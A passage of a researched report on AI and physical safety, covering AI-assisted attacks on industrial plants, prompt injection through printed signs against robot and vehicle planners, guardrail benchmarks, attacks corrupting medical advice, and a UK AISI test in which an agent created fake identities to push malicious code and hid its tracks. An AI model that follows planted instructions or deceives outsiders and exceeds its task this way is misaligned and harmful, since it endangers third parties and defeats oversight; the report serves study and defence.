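Martin gives two other reasons for the low toll. Only a few states can carry out the most damaging operations, which take years to prepare, and these states generally weigh the consequences first. Defenders can also use the same tools as attackers, for example to scan for weaknesses. Few attackers have seriously tried to get past the protection, so we can't yet tell how much of the low toll is due to safe design and how much to attackers' restraint. Triton's makers did try, and the plant seems to have escaped harm partly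 because they made a mistake.

### AI on the attacker's side

Martin's explanation rests partly on the limited number of capable attackers, and he thinks this is the part AI threatens most. To do physical damage, an attacker has to understand how a particular plant works, which used to take scarce specialists a long time. Tests in 2026 suggest that AI models can now do much of this work.

In October 2026, the American contractor Booz Allen published tests of AI models in an isolated industrial laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. They navigated unfamiliar systems, tried other routes when blocked, and moved physical equipment. They got from a foothold at the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

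The result covers the early part of the chain. The 16 minutes began after a break-in at the network's edge. Making equipment move is different from driving a process into a dangerous state despite its safety system. A laboratory is also simpler than a real plant, where old equipment may behave in undocumented ways. Booz Allen sells defences against AI attackers, so it benefits from alarming results, though that doesn't make them wrong.

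Another Booz Allen test suggests that models can also carry out the break-in. The company tested 18 American and Chinese models and reports that a leading one could get into a network and take full control of it without human guidance (Booz Allen, 2026).

The security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to plan the steps of an attack without carrying it out. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three of the ten produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in 18% to 32%. The best foreign open-weight model reached 36%, and the best American open-weight model reached 5%.

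The choice of model made a large difference to these rates, but nobody carried out the plans, and a plan that looks sound can fail if the plant has a valve it didn't account for. Frenos also withheld the models' names, so others can't easily repeat the test. The rates could also be too low, because Frenos used a fairly simple setup, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks better tools would have helped the models. Sabin adds that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attempt might disrupt a plant.

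Defenders benefit from the same speed. Anthropic says the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, used the company's AI, Claude, to recreate attacks on a model water treatment plant so that defenders could study them. The laboratory estimated that this took three hours instead of several weeks. But finding a weakness sooner helps a real plant only if its owner can fix it, and many owners can't update a running system quickly without risking the service it provides.

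AI therefore mainly makes the first steps of an attack that could injure people easier, and more people may be able to attempt them. It doesn't weaken a mechanical relief valve, but operators of plants whose last protection is software have more reason to worry, because a model that can work out an unfamiliar control system may be able to work out the safety controller too.

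## How attacks on AI models lead to harm

An attacker may be able to misdirect an AI model without breaking into any system. For example, if the model controls a robot with a camera, a printed note within the camera's view may misdirect it. By contrast, the attackers who used the Triton malware had to get into a petrochemical plant's network before they could reach its safety controllers.

### An attack without a break-in

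Engineers can restrict access to most of the channels through which ordinary software takes commands. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) recounts that research on attacks against robots used to concentrate on those channels, such as the network and the software that connects a robot's parts. Many newer robots use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text together, to turn a request into a plan. The model also reads any words in front of the robot's camera. Like a chatbot, it can mistake data for instructions, so an attacker may be able to carry out prompt injection with a note on a table, which the model follows as if the robot's operator had written it.

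Attackers can manipulate an AI system through its sensors or training data, as well as through words. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on embodied AI, which acts through a body or machine. In some experiments, sound waves made a motion sensor register movement that wasn't happening. In others, sound disturbed a camera's image stabilisation and blurred the picture. An attacker can also poison the training data so that a robot behaves normally until a particular object comes into view.

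An attacker may only want to stop a robot. Ma and colleagues describe an attack that uses altered images to freeze a robot in the middle of a task. A stopped factory arm is usually harmless, but a car that freezes on a motorway or a robot that freezes while lifting a patient is dangerous.

A chatbot's developer can delay an answer for a second while a filter checks it. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), robots often can't wait, because a correct decision may be useless if it comes too late. A filter also can't undo a robot's movement.

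Attacks that use physical signs also have limits. A sign works only on machines that pass it, whereas a malicious web page can reach every AI agent that reads it. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) assumed that the attacker knew the robot's task and standing instructions. Even then, some of their signs failed, and one that failed in one set of colours worked in another. Bystanders might also notice a strange sign and take it down, although the team found that signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, and many English speakers couldn't read those.

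### One sign, four layers

Burbano and colleagues tried their signs on a small robotic vehicle, using a model to choose the driving command from the camera's picture. They parked a second vehicle in front of the first, so that the right command was to stop, and printed a sign inviting the first vehicle to go ahead. Without a sign, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrongly chose to proceed about 4% of the time. This rose to 88% with the sign on the parked vehicle and 93% with the sign beside it. For InternVL, an open model, the rate rose from 17% to 54% with the sign on the parked vehicle and 42% with the sign beside it.

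The sign's effect passes through four layers before anything gets hit: perception, planning, control and motion.

In the perception layer, the camera works and the model reads the words correctly, but this layer could still catch the attack by checking whether the words fit the scene. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes such a defence. In one test, an unprotected driving model turned right because of an arrow on a roadside advertisement, while the protected system classified the advertisement as irrelevant and drove straight on. The defence can't simply remove all text from the picture, because a car has to read road signs.

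The vehicle's model failed at planning. One of GPT-4o's written explanations included the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but treated the sign as a hint that it was safe to go forward. If that explanation reflects how the model reached its answer, the model had the information it needed but gave the sign more weight. A second check that compares the plan with the obstacles in view could catch this error.

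The control layer turns "proceed" into wheel speed and steering. It can reject a command that is too fast or too sharp for the vehicle. But a command to roll forward slowly is ordinary, and nothing in it shows that it came from a piece of paper. The controller could catch it only if it had its own measurement of the distance ahead.

Once the vehicle is moving towards a collision, a bumper switch or an automatic brake can still prevent it. For this reason, *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the physical layer the last line of defence against physical harm. If nothing stops the vehicle, the severity of the harm, from a scratch to a death, depends largely on the vehicle's weight and speed.

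The experiment covers only perception and planning, because the team scored commands from photographs taken on the vehicle and didn't count collisions. An independent brake would probably have prevented most collisions, since a parked vehicle is easy to detect. In another of the team's tests, a drone in a flight simulator had to choose between landing on a clear roof and one covered in debris. It always chose the clear one, but after the team put a sign on the other roof, it chose the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs. A device that stops the drone near solid objects wouldn't help here, because the drone has to touch down on something.

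### Four claims about robots that plan in words

Ma and colleagues argue that neither the weaknesses of language models nor the older theory of attacks on machines fully explains why these robots fail. They make four claims about what is missing, drawing on other researchers' experiments.

The rival view is that robots could crush people long before they could process language, and that engineers already know how to prevent it. *ANNIE* (2025) describes two methods from the international guidance on robots that work beside people. In one, the robot stops when a person enters its workspace and stays stopped until the person leaves. In the other, sensors track how far the person is from the robot, and the robot slows down as that distance shrinks. Both methods work the same way whether the robot is moving because of a bug, a bad plan or an attack. Koelemij (2026), who has worked in process automation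 for over 45 years, comes close to this view in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*. He argues that every controller can eventually be wrong, so the final protection has to be outside it.

**A sensible instruction can produce an unsafe movement, even without an attacker.** If a robot is told to "quickly grasp the fragile glass", it may accelerate too fast for friction to hold the glass, which then slips. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) reports 40 runs in which a low-cost physical robot arm put groceries in a box. The arm succeeded in 26 runs, but in 4 of those it pushed other objects too far or failed to keep a stable grip. With so few runs, the true share of unsafe successes could be anywhere from about 6% to 34%, and a pushed carton is a mild harm.

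Robot engineers would be unlikely to dispute this claim. They limit speed and force because a robot can move unsafely even when it is doing the correct task. The claim is a better argument against people who think a well-behaved language model is enough to make a robot safe.

**The same action can be safe in one physical state and dangerous in another.** Control engineers write this as

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

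where *s*ₜ is the state of the robot and its surroundings at time *t*, *a*ₜ is the action, and *f* is the physics that produces the next state. Pushing a box to the edge of a table is fine during cleaning and dangerous if someone is sitting underneath. Ma and colleagues conclude that no check made once, before the robot moves, can be enough.

That is a serious problem for a filter that reads a plan and approves it. It matters much less for the rival view, because a robot that adjusts its speed to its distance from the nearest person already checks the state continuously. But measuring distance doesn't detect whether the cup in the robot's gripper is full of boiling water.

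**Small errors grow as a robot repeats its cycle of looking, deciding and moving.** If something partly hides a cup, the robot may misjudge where it is, plan the wrong reach and knock the cup over, which makes the next picture harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues add that the perception software rarely passes on how uncertain its estimates are, so the robot continues at full speed when it should slow down and look again.

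Engineers use feedback mainly to shrink errors, so this claim is too general. If each pass through the loop multiplies the error by 1.1, the error is nearly seven times as large after 20 passes, but if each pass multiplies it by 0.9, the error falls to about an eighth. Most working robots must shrink their errors most of the time, or they would fail at tasks such as picking up objects. An attacker can spoil this correction by supplying the same false information on every pass. The drone in the simulator kept taking new pictures as it moved, but the sign kept appearing in them.

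**Steps that are safe individually can be unsafe together.** In a typical robot, one part picks the most plausible goal, another finds the most efficient path to it, and a third follows that path as closely as it can. Each part may work perfectly even though none is designed to minimise the risk to a person in the room. A robot might put a pan on the stove, lay a towel beside it and turn on the heat. Each step would pass a check for speed and force, but the towel could catch fire. Koelemij describes an industrial case in which a manipulated AI system makes small changes to a plant's settings that each look reasonable but together use up the plant's safety margin.

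Supporters of the rival view have a good answer to this for a chemical plant. A relief valve opens at a certain pressure, even if 50 harmless steps led to it. This works because one measurable quantity marks the danger, and a kitchen has nothing equivalent. One example is a robot that hands a knife to a toddler, given by Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a research organisation on the safety of such machines. They say existing standards cover only harm on impact, and this robot could pass the knife gently and well within its limits.

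So the rival view is strongest for an arm in a fenced factory cell. It weakens as robots take open-ended requests among people, because the harm then depends more on what the robot does than on how hard it hits. Google's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) similarly says that its robot model has to work with conventional safety controllers, but that a general-purpose robot also needs to respect physical safety in places nobody has laid out for it. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) notes that over-cautious stops cut productivity, which gives owners a commercial reason to loosen the protections that the rival view depends on.

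### What the experiments measured

In 2018, researchers altered road signs so that people could still read them but a model could not. In 2024, the BadRobot, RoboPAIR and POEX attacks jailbroke robots controlled by language models, mostly in simulation. This work showed that such attacks were possible, but on models that are now old. Experiments published in 2026 give a better idea of how often attacks succeed and what stops them, although several still use GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

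*ExecGap* (2026) used a printed pattern to disrupt the model controlling real robot arms. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used jailbreaks to push a household agent in simulated homes towards causing fires, electric shocks and poisonings. The table lists these with the other attacks.

| Experiment | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *ExecGap* | Real arms, in three pairings of arm and model, with 50 clean and 50 attacked trials each | Task success fell from 64% to 28%, 74% to 36% and 86% to 48% |
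| Samarakoon and colleagues | Photographs of a real workspace, no arm movement, 1,800 attacked trials per model | Attack succeeded in 27% of trials with GPT-4o, 29% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5% with Qwen3-VL-32B |
| Burbano and colleagues, vehicle | Photographs taken on a real vehicle | Wrong command in 88% to 93% of cases with GPT-4o, 42% to 54% with InternVL |
| Burbano and colleagues, drone | Flight simulator | Drone diverted to the unsafe roof in 92% of runs |
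| Wang and colleagues | Simulated homes, 300 unsafe instructions under each of five attacks | 48% ended in the intended harm |

The *ExecGap* results are the best evidence that an attack still works with real lighting, cameras and motors. With 50 trials in each condition, chance would rarely produce gaps of 36 to 38 percentage points. But the experiment counted failed tasks, and an arm's failure to put an object in its place is usually harmless. The arms also failed in 14% to 36% of trials without any attack, so an owner could easily mistake sabotage for ordinary unreliability.

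Samarakoon and colleagues asked each model to put fruit in the blue basket while a note lay on the table. The average success rates understate what an attacker could do, because they cover 20 different notes and an attacker would choose one of the more effective ones. Five notes looked like ordinary labels and never worked. Another five claimed authority, such as a safety rule or a system update, and worked in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the operator had phrased the task. The most effective note posed as an order from the operator and worked in an average of 80% of trials across the three models.

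The team also separated noticing a note from obeying it. A model's chance of falling for the attack is roughly

P(mentions the note) × P(complies, given that it mentions the note).

GPT-4o mentioned the note 35.1% of the time and complied in 76.7% of those cases, so it did both 27% of the time. Gemini mentioned the note more often (52%) but complied less often when it did (56%). Qwen had the lowest rates, mentioning the note 24% of the time and complying in 21% of those cases. A developer could therefore lower the risk by making a model less likely to notice stray text or less likely to follow it. Making it less likely to follow the text seems better for a robot that has to read labels.

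Attacks on Gemini succeeded 41% of the time when the command spelled out the whole sorting rule, compared with 21% for a short command. Operators might expect the opposite, since a detailed command seems to leave less room for manipulation. The researchers suggest that a stated rule gives the attacker something to overwrite.

Three simple defences greatly reduced successful attacks. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene cut them by 99% on Gemini but only 75% on GPT-4o. Asking the model to check its plan in a separate step cut them by 90% on Gemini and 85% on GPT-4o. Painting over all text in the image before the model received it stopped every attack in 5,400 trials. This last defence suits a robot that sorts fruit, but not one that hands out medicine, because that robot has to read the labels.

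### Guardrails that block too little or too much

Robot engineers try to guarantee that a machine stays within set limits. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) observes that developers of guardrails for AI models mostly treat safety as something to measure by testing. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test on six guardrails, attaching each to the same household agent. They also gave the agent 300 safe instructions to see how often each guardrail interfered. The table shows some of the results with GPT-4o as the agent's planner.

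| Guardrail | What it checks | Attacks that ended in harm | Safe instructions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 47.7% | None |
| AgentSpec | Each action, against fixed rules | 35.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | The instruction, before planning | 20.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | The finished plan | 21.2% | 21.7% |
| EMBGuard | The finished plan | 19.6% | 31.1% |
| RoboSafe | Each action, with a language model's help | 5.8% | 91.0% |

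RoboSafe appears to perform best except in the last column. It intervened in about 93% of the attacks and 91% of the safe tasks, so it hardly distinguished between them. The agent completed only 11% of safe tasks with RoboSafe attached, compared with 65% on its own. RoboSafe's checks also took about 23 seconds per task, which might be tolerable when a robot is folding laundry but not when it has to react immediately, such as to catch a falling child.

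Llama Guard's check of the instruction is far better at telling attacks from safe tasks. It intervened in 60% of attacks and under 3% of safe tasks, but a fifth of the attacks still ended in harm. By the measure used in the reactor calculation, the guardrail cut harm by a factor of about 2.4. That would be too little for a protective device in a factory, where even the lowest safety integrity level requires a factor of at least 10.

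Adding the camera's picture made two of the guardrails worse at stopping attacks. When Llama Guard was given the picture along with the plan, harm rose from 21% to 34%, while the share of safe instructions it blocked fell from 22% to 12%. Wang and colleagues suspect that a picture of a normal kitchen makes a dangerous instruction look more innocent.

The 48% figure for the unguarded agent may rise as agents improve. That agent failed at about a third of safe tasks, so some attacks probably failed because it couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions. A more capable agent that was just as easy to manipulate would do more damage.

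### Software agents and the people who trust them

Most AI agents have no body, and an attack on one usually causes digital harm first. For example, a hypothetical household assistant can read email, pay bills and control the heating. An attacker sends an invitation with a hidden instruction. The assistant reads the invitation while summarising the day's messages, treats the instruction as part of its task and uses one of its tools to carry it out. Depending on the tool, this can leak private messages, take money from the bank account, or switch on an electric heater with a coat hanging over it, which may burn the house down.

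The attack is the same in all three cases until the assistant uses the tool. Digital harm becomes physical when the heater comes on, and a filter on the assistant's written replies might not detect the command to turn it on. Koelemij makes the related point that the risk from industrial AI depends less on what a model can do than on what its owners let it change. The household's simplest protection is probably to require a person to press a button before the heater starts.

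When an attack corrupts a model's advice, a person has to act on that advice before anything physical happens. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested how easily an attacker could corrupt medical advice. They simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models in 12 medical scenarios. Partway through, hidden instructions altered the patient's message, sometimes adding fabricated research. The models then gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations, compared with 4 of 108 without the attack. In 75 of the 108 attacked conversations, the unsafe recommendation persisted after the patient asked about safety.

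The team then tried the most dangerous scenario on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The models recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in 14 of 15 attacked conversations and in none of the 15 conversations without an attack. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* had found a similar weakness in the much older GPT-4, which recommended dangerous drug combinations in 81% of attacked cases and 0.5% of normal ones, and the problem remained in newer models in late 2025.

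The threat to patients is hard to judge from these rates. In the test of the three larger models, the attacker's code ran in the patient's browser and changed the message before it was sent. An attacker with that much control could probably replace the model's answer on the screen and wouldn't need to fool the model. The result is more worrying for systems that fetch outside documents, where an attacker might plant the same false evidence without access to the patient's computer.

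Nobody was harmed, because the patients were simulated. A real patient would be physically harmed only after believing the advice, obtaining the drug and swallowing it. A pharmacist or doctor might prevent this by refusing to supply thalidomide. That safeguard is missing in the study's milder scenarios, such as red ginseng for a patient who is bleeding, because anyone can buy ginseng.

Koelemij notes that in a plant, too, an AI system that only advises can change how operators set targets, read alarms and schedule maintenance. An operator who follows a corrupted recommendation takes the physical step that the attacker couldn't.

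### What the incident databases record

Incident records should show whether attackers have done what laboratory results show they could do. For *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, Tuovinen and Halunen searched six public databases in November 2023. Four collect AI incidents and similar cases, the largest with about 1,400 entries, and two cover cybersecurity in general. They counted only entries describing a confirmed event in which someone deliberately exploited a weakness in the AI part of a system and caused real harm.

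Six incidents met all the conditions, and none was a physical injury:

- Trolls taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post hate speech.
- People made small changes to false posts about COVID-19 so that Facebook's filters missed them.
- Users took over a Twitter bot by prompt injection.
- A coordinated group got a video of a suicide past TikTok's filters.
- Fraudsters fooled the facial recognition on a Chinese tax system and made $77 million from false invoices.
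- Someone planted malicious code in software that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, depends on.

The PyTorch case arguably shouldn't be included, because it was an ordinary software supply chain attack that didn't exploit a weakness in any model. The TikTok case comes closest to bodily harm, since the recorded harm was that people were traumatised by what they saw.

Another 27 incidents met three conditions fully and one partly, and 8 more had too little detail to classify. Attacks on self-driving vehicles and customer-service robots appear only in these weaker groups, most of which were demonstrations by people who meant no harm. Tuovinen and Halunen warn against drawing strong conclusions from the number of incidents involving cars, because journalists and researchers pay cars so much attention.

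They offer four explanations for the short list. Attackers may rarely exploit AI systems. Victims may keep quiet to protect their reputations. Reports may exist outside these databases, or the keyword search may have missed them. They assume that all four played a part. Neither of the two cybersecurity databases produced a match, which suggests a problem with the records. The people who run them may not count weaknesses in AI models as vulnerabilities. The search also predates most of the agents and robots in the experiments above, so it is poor evidence of how many attacks cause harm in 2026.

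It can be hard to decide what counts as a vulnerability in an AI model. Tuovinen and Halunen point out that some people see a jailbroken chatbot as a breached system, while others see it as a general-purpose tool that someone has misused. The harm a flaw can cause also depends on the product. If a model follows instructions in stray text, that is a nuisance in a photo album but dangerous in a car. A database that lists the flaw without saying how the model is used therefore can't show who might get hurt.

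The evidence of an attack can also disappear. Burbano and colleagues describe an attacker who displays a message on a screen and removes it once the vehicle has passed. That leaves only a wrong turn, which a car can also make without being attacked. Feng and colleagues note that a laser aimed at a car's sensor can cause the same failure as an accidental reflection.

Neprash and colleagues could estimate hospital deaths because each ransomware attack had a known date and the hospitals had thousands of patients to compare. An attack that hides an instruction in a web page has no such date, and the people who read the resulting advice are scattered. To connect one injury to one attack, an investigator would need the exact input the model received, its output and a record of what the machine or person did next. A patient who took the wrong drug is unlikely to have kept the conversation, and even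 a saved copy might not include the attacker's hidden text.

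## How safety failures cause security breaches, and how the two protections conflict

Safety measures can let attackers in, and security measures can hurt people. An AI agent may also try to break into someone else's computers on its own because that seems to be a way to finish its task.

### Safety measures that let attackers in

Many safety measures give somebody a quick way to reach or stop a machine, and an attacker can often use the same route. Zhao lists remote diagnostic ports, emergency maintenance passwords and the links that deliver software updates. A diagnostic port lets an infusion pump's maker spot a failing motor before it harms a patient, but strangers can try to connect to it too. An emergency password has to work even when the person in charge is asleep, so staff tend to share it and rarely change it. An update link lets a carmaker correct faulty braking software in every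 car within days, but an attacker who takes over the link can also reach every car.

Attackers can also misuse a shutdown. If a safety system stops a plant whenever a reading looks dangerous, anyone who can forge the reading can stop the plant. Triton's makers shut down a plant, apparently without meaning to. In August 2023, saboteurs in Poland halted more than 20 trains by broadcasting the radio tones that order nearby trains to make an emergency stop. Nobody was hurt. The signal needs no password, because railway workers have to be able to send it the moment they see danger. Leaving out the password was reasonable, since a missed stop may kill people and a false one delays trains. But repeated false stops could tempt operators to switch a safety system off, which would leave them unprotected against real faults.

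### The Safety Graph study

In *Safety Graph*, Podder, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied a weakness that appears only while staff are responding to a fault. They asked whether an attacker who had gained access to the office network could rupture the reactor in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant long used as an engineering benchmark.

Engineers usually answer such a question with separate diagrams. An attack graph shows how an intruder can move from one computer to the next. A fault tree shows which combinations of failures lead to a serious failure. An event tree starts from a fault and follows the safeguards in order, such as the alarm, the operator's response and the automatic protection, to show what the fault leads to.

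Podder and colleagues combined all three in one model made of true-or-false statements, such as "the workstation is connected". Every attack step, failure and safeguard became an action, which can happen only if certain statements are true. If *s* is the set of statements that are true now, then after action *a* the set becomes

*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

where del(*a*) contains the statements that the action makes false and add(*a*) those it makes true. A planning program then searched for the shortest series of actions ending in a rupture. The model had 19 attack nodes, 32 faults and about 190 safeguards, and the search took 0.8 seconds.

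Using only the attack graph and the fault tree, the program found no way for an attacker to rupture the reactor. The attacker could find the operator's screen on the network, locate the controller, get past the firewall and send a false command that made the pressure drop, but could get no further.

The route continued once the researchers added the event tree. The false command set off an alarm, which the operator noticed, and the safety procedure required the operator to check the controller's program from an engineering workstation. That workstation was normally off the network, but once the operator connected it, the attacker could break into it and load a program with a corrupted pressure setting into the controller. The protection then failed and the reactor ruptured, 19 steps after the start. The operator had followed the procedure correctly and might have thought the problem was solved.

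In the model, skipping the check protects the operator from this attack, but a genuine error in the controller's program would then go unnoticed. Podder and colleagues instead recommend isolating the workstation during the check. When they made that change, the attack failed because the attacker could not find the workstation.

The comparison with and without the event tree is weaker than it looks, because in the model the failures that end in a rupture can't begin until the event tree has finished, whatever its outcome. Leaving the event tree out therefore rules out a rupture automatically. A fairer test keeps the event tree and changes only whether the operator connects the workstation. The route still disappears when the operator doesn't connect it.

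The team also replayed the plan on a test bench of virtual machines running real control software, connected to the simulated plant. They cracked a password and wrote a false value to the controller, and the tank pressure fell. After the check brought the workstation online, they uploaded the malicious program, and the pressure rose past its limit. This confirms that the computer steps work with ordinary hacking tools. The test is weaker evidence of a physical rupture, because the plan assumes that a pressure sensor for the relief system fails, and a spring-loaded relief valve doesn't need a sensor.

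### Security measures that create hazards

The conflict over locked exits has killed people. In 1911, a fire at the Triangle garment factory in New York killed 146 workers, many of them trapped behind a door that the owners kept locked, partly to prevent theft. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out, and the designers expected any attacker to be outside the cockpit. In 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out. The door worked as designed, so the captain couldn't get back in, and the co-pilot flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

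Security software can hinder an emergency response in a similar way. Suppose the owner of the invented reactor adds a login to the operator's screen. The delay and the occasional forgotten password raise the share of alarms the operator misses from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5, which doubles bursts from control faults from 5 to 10 in 10 million years. A successful attack causes a burst only if the relief valve also fails, which happens 1 time in 100, so the login makes up for the added bursts if it prevents just one successful attack every 20,000 years.

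That trade-off seems worthwhile, but the owner may be able to avoid it. The owner could let anyone in the control room stop the feed without logging in, and require a login only to open it or change a setting. An intruder who reached the stop button could then halt production but not overfill the vessel.

Patches are harder to arrange this way, because any patch to the controller changes the program that the safety engineers approved.

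### The CrowdStrike outage

The largest recent example occurred on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to a program that monitors Windows computers for signs of attack. No attacker was involved. The program runs in the most privileged part of the operating system, partly so that malware can't easily switch it off. The update made the program look for a 21st item in a list of 20, so it read memory it shouldn't have and Windows crashed. Because the program loads early, many computers crashed again every time they restarted.

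CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that kept crashing couldn't reliably download a correction, so staff had to repair many of them by hand. They often also needed a recovery key if the disk was encrypted, so encryption, another security measure, slowed the repairs.

Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day, or nearly 5% of those scheduled worldwide, according to the aviation data company Cirium. Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 over five days. Parametrix, which analyses such outages for insurers, put the direct losses of America's largest companies at $5.4 billion.

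Tully, Dameff and colleagues at the University of California San Diego scanned hospital networks from outside to measure the effect, and detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals (34%). Of the 1,098 services affected, 239, such as access to health records, directly concerned patients. CrowdStrike rejected the study, partly because the researchers hadn't checked which hospitals used its software. A Microsoft cloud failure at about the same time may also explain some of the disruption. But an outside scan misses systems that aren't visible from the internet, and it can't show whether any patient died.

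Security companies send new detection rules to everyone at once because attackers move quickly. If CrowdStrike had started with a small group of machines, it would probably have found the fault within minutes, but the other machines would have gone without the new rules for a few hours. CrowdStrike later began releasing such updates in stages. Hospitals and airlines could also have been more careful about running the same privileged program on every machine, because the program meant to protect them from attackers became the common cause of failure.

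### An AI system that attacks outsiders

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, was testing how well AI models can hack. According to its *Incident Report*, it asked agents to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network and ran the task 122 times with seven models. It left internet access on to match the tools a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Neither condition reflects how the public normally uses these models.

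In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under another name. The maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

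The nine runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts and material it had left behind. Nine in 43 is therefore a poor estimate of how often an agent would do this on its own.

UK AISI accepts part of the blame. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the internet or avoid deceiving people, because this hadn't seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task seem impossible to complete within its limits. But in other runs, the agents attacked even though they had everything they needed for the task.

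Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic's first response, which stressed the need to discuss how to test capable agents safely. By October the company was more critical of its own model and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

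### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", so it might have mistaken them for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a shorter summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue. Another AI system simulated the internet, so the model's actions could not reach real people.

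Mythos 5 attacked in every sample, even with 16 such additions. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, about four additions were enough for it to say more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The instruction clearly had an effect, but an operator would normally set such limits in the task's instructions, not the summary, and other parts of the summary contradicted the new section.

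The model often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer wasn't real. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the mistakes were random, some should have supported the opposite conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues call this pattern "motivated reasoning".

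Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that a newer OpenAI model behaved similarly, and did so more often than two of its predecessors.

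Claude Opus 5.5 didn't attack in the replay. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they detect that they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think detecting the test may explain part of the improvement. If so, the replay is weaker evidence of how Opus 5.5 would behave in ordinary use.

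### Neither an accident nor an attacker

The attack resembles an accident in that nobody at UK AISI or Anthropic intended it, but unlike a worn valve, the agent studied the people in its way and hid what it had done. A second reviewer will probably notice what the first missed by chance, but an agent that invents people to persuade the first reviewer can deceive the second in the same way.

The incident isn't a normal attack either. No outsider had taken control of the model, and UK AISI concludes that it was only trying to complete its task. The model didn't have to escape from anything, since its operators had given it the internet connection.

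Judged by the direction of harm, the same incident was a safety failure for UK AISI, whose own system was harming people outside, and an ordinary security threat for the maintainer, because a stranger was trying to slip malicious code into the project. Refusing the code was the right defence whether the stranger was a person or a model.

Other cases are closer to accidents. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude was told during a test that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. If a model attacks a real computer after its operators have wrongly said that everything is simulated, the attack is much easier to excuse than what Mythos 5 did in the replay.

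Engineers can at least rerun an AI attacker. This doesn't give researchers the attack rate that the reactor calculation lacked, but it lets them measure how often a model tries to attack under given conditions. Three attacks in 25 samples is such a rate, although the sample is so small that the true figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The larger problem is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test, so a high rate is more informative than a low one. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even if the model says it is in a simulation, because some models say this during real use too.

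### Models as insider risks

One proposal treats a capable agent as an insider risk, like an employee who could misuse legitimate access. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, addresses the similar threat of a model misusing its access inside an organisation. UK AISI also warns about agents that have privileged access and exceed their authority.

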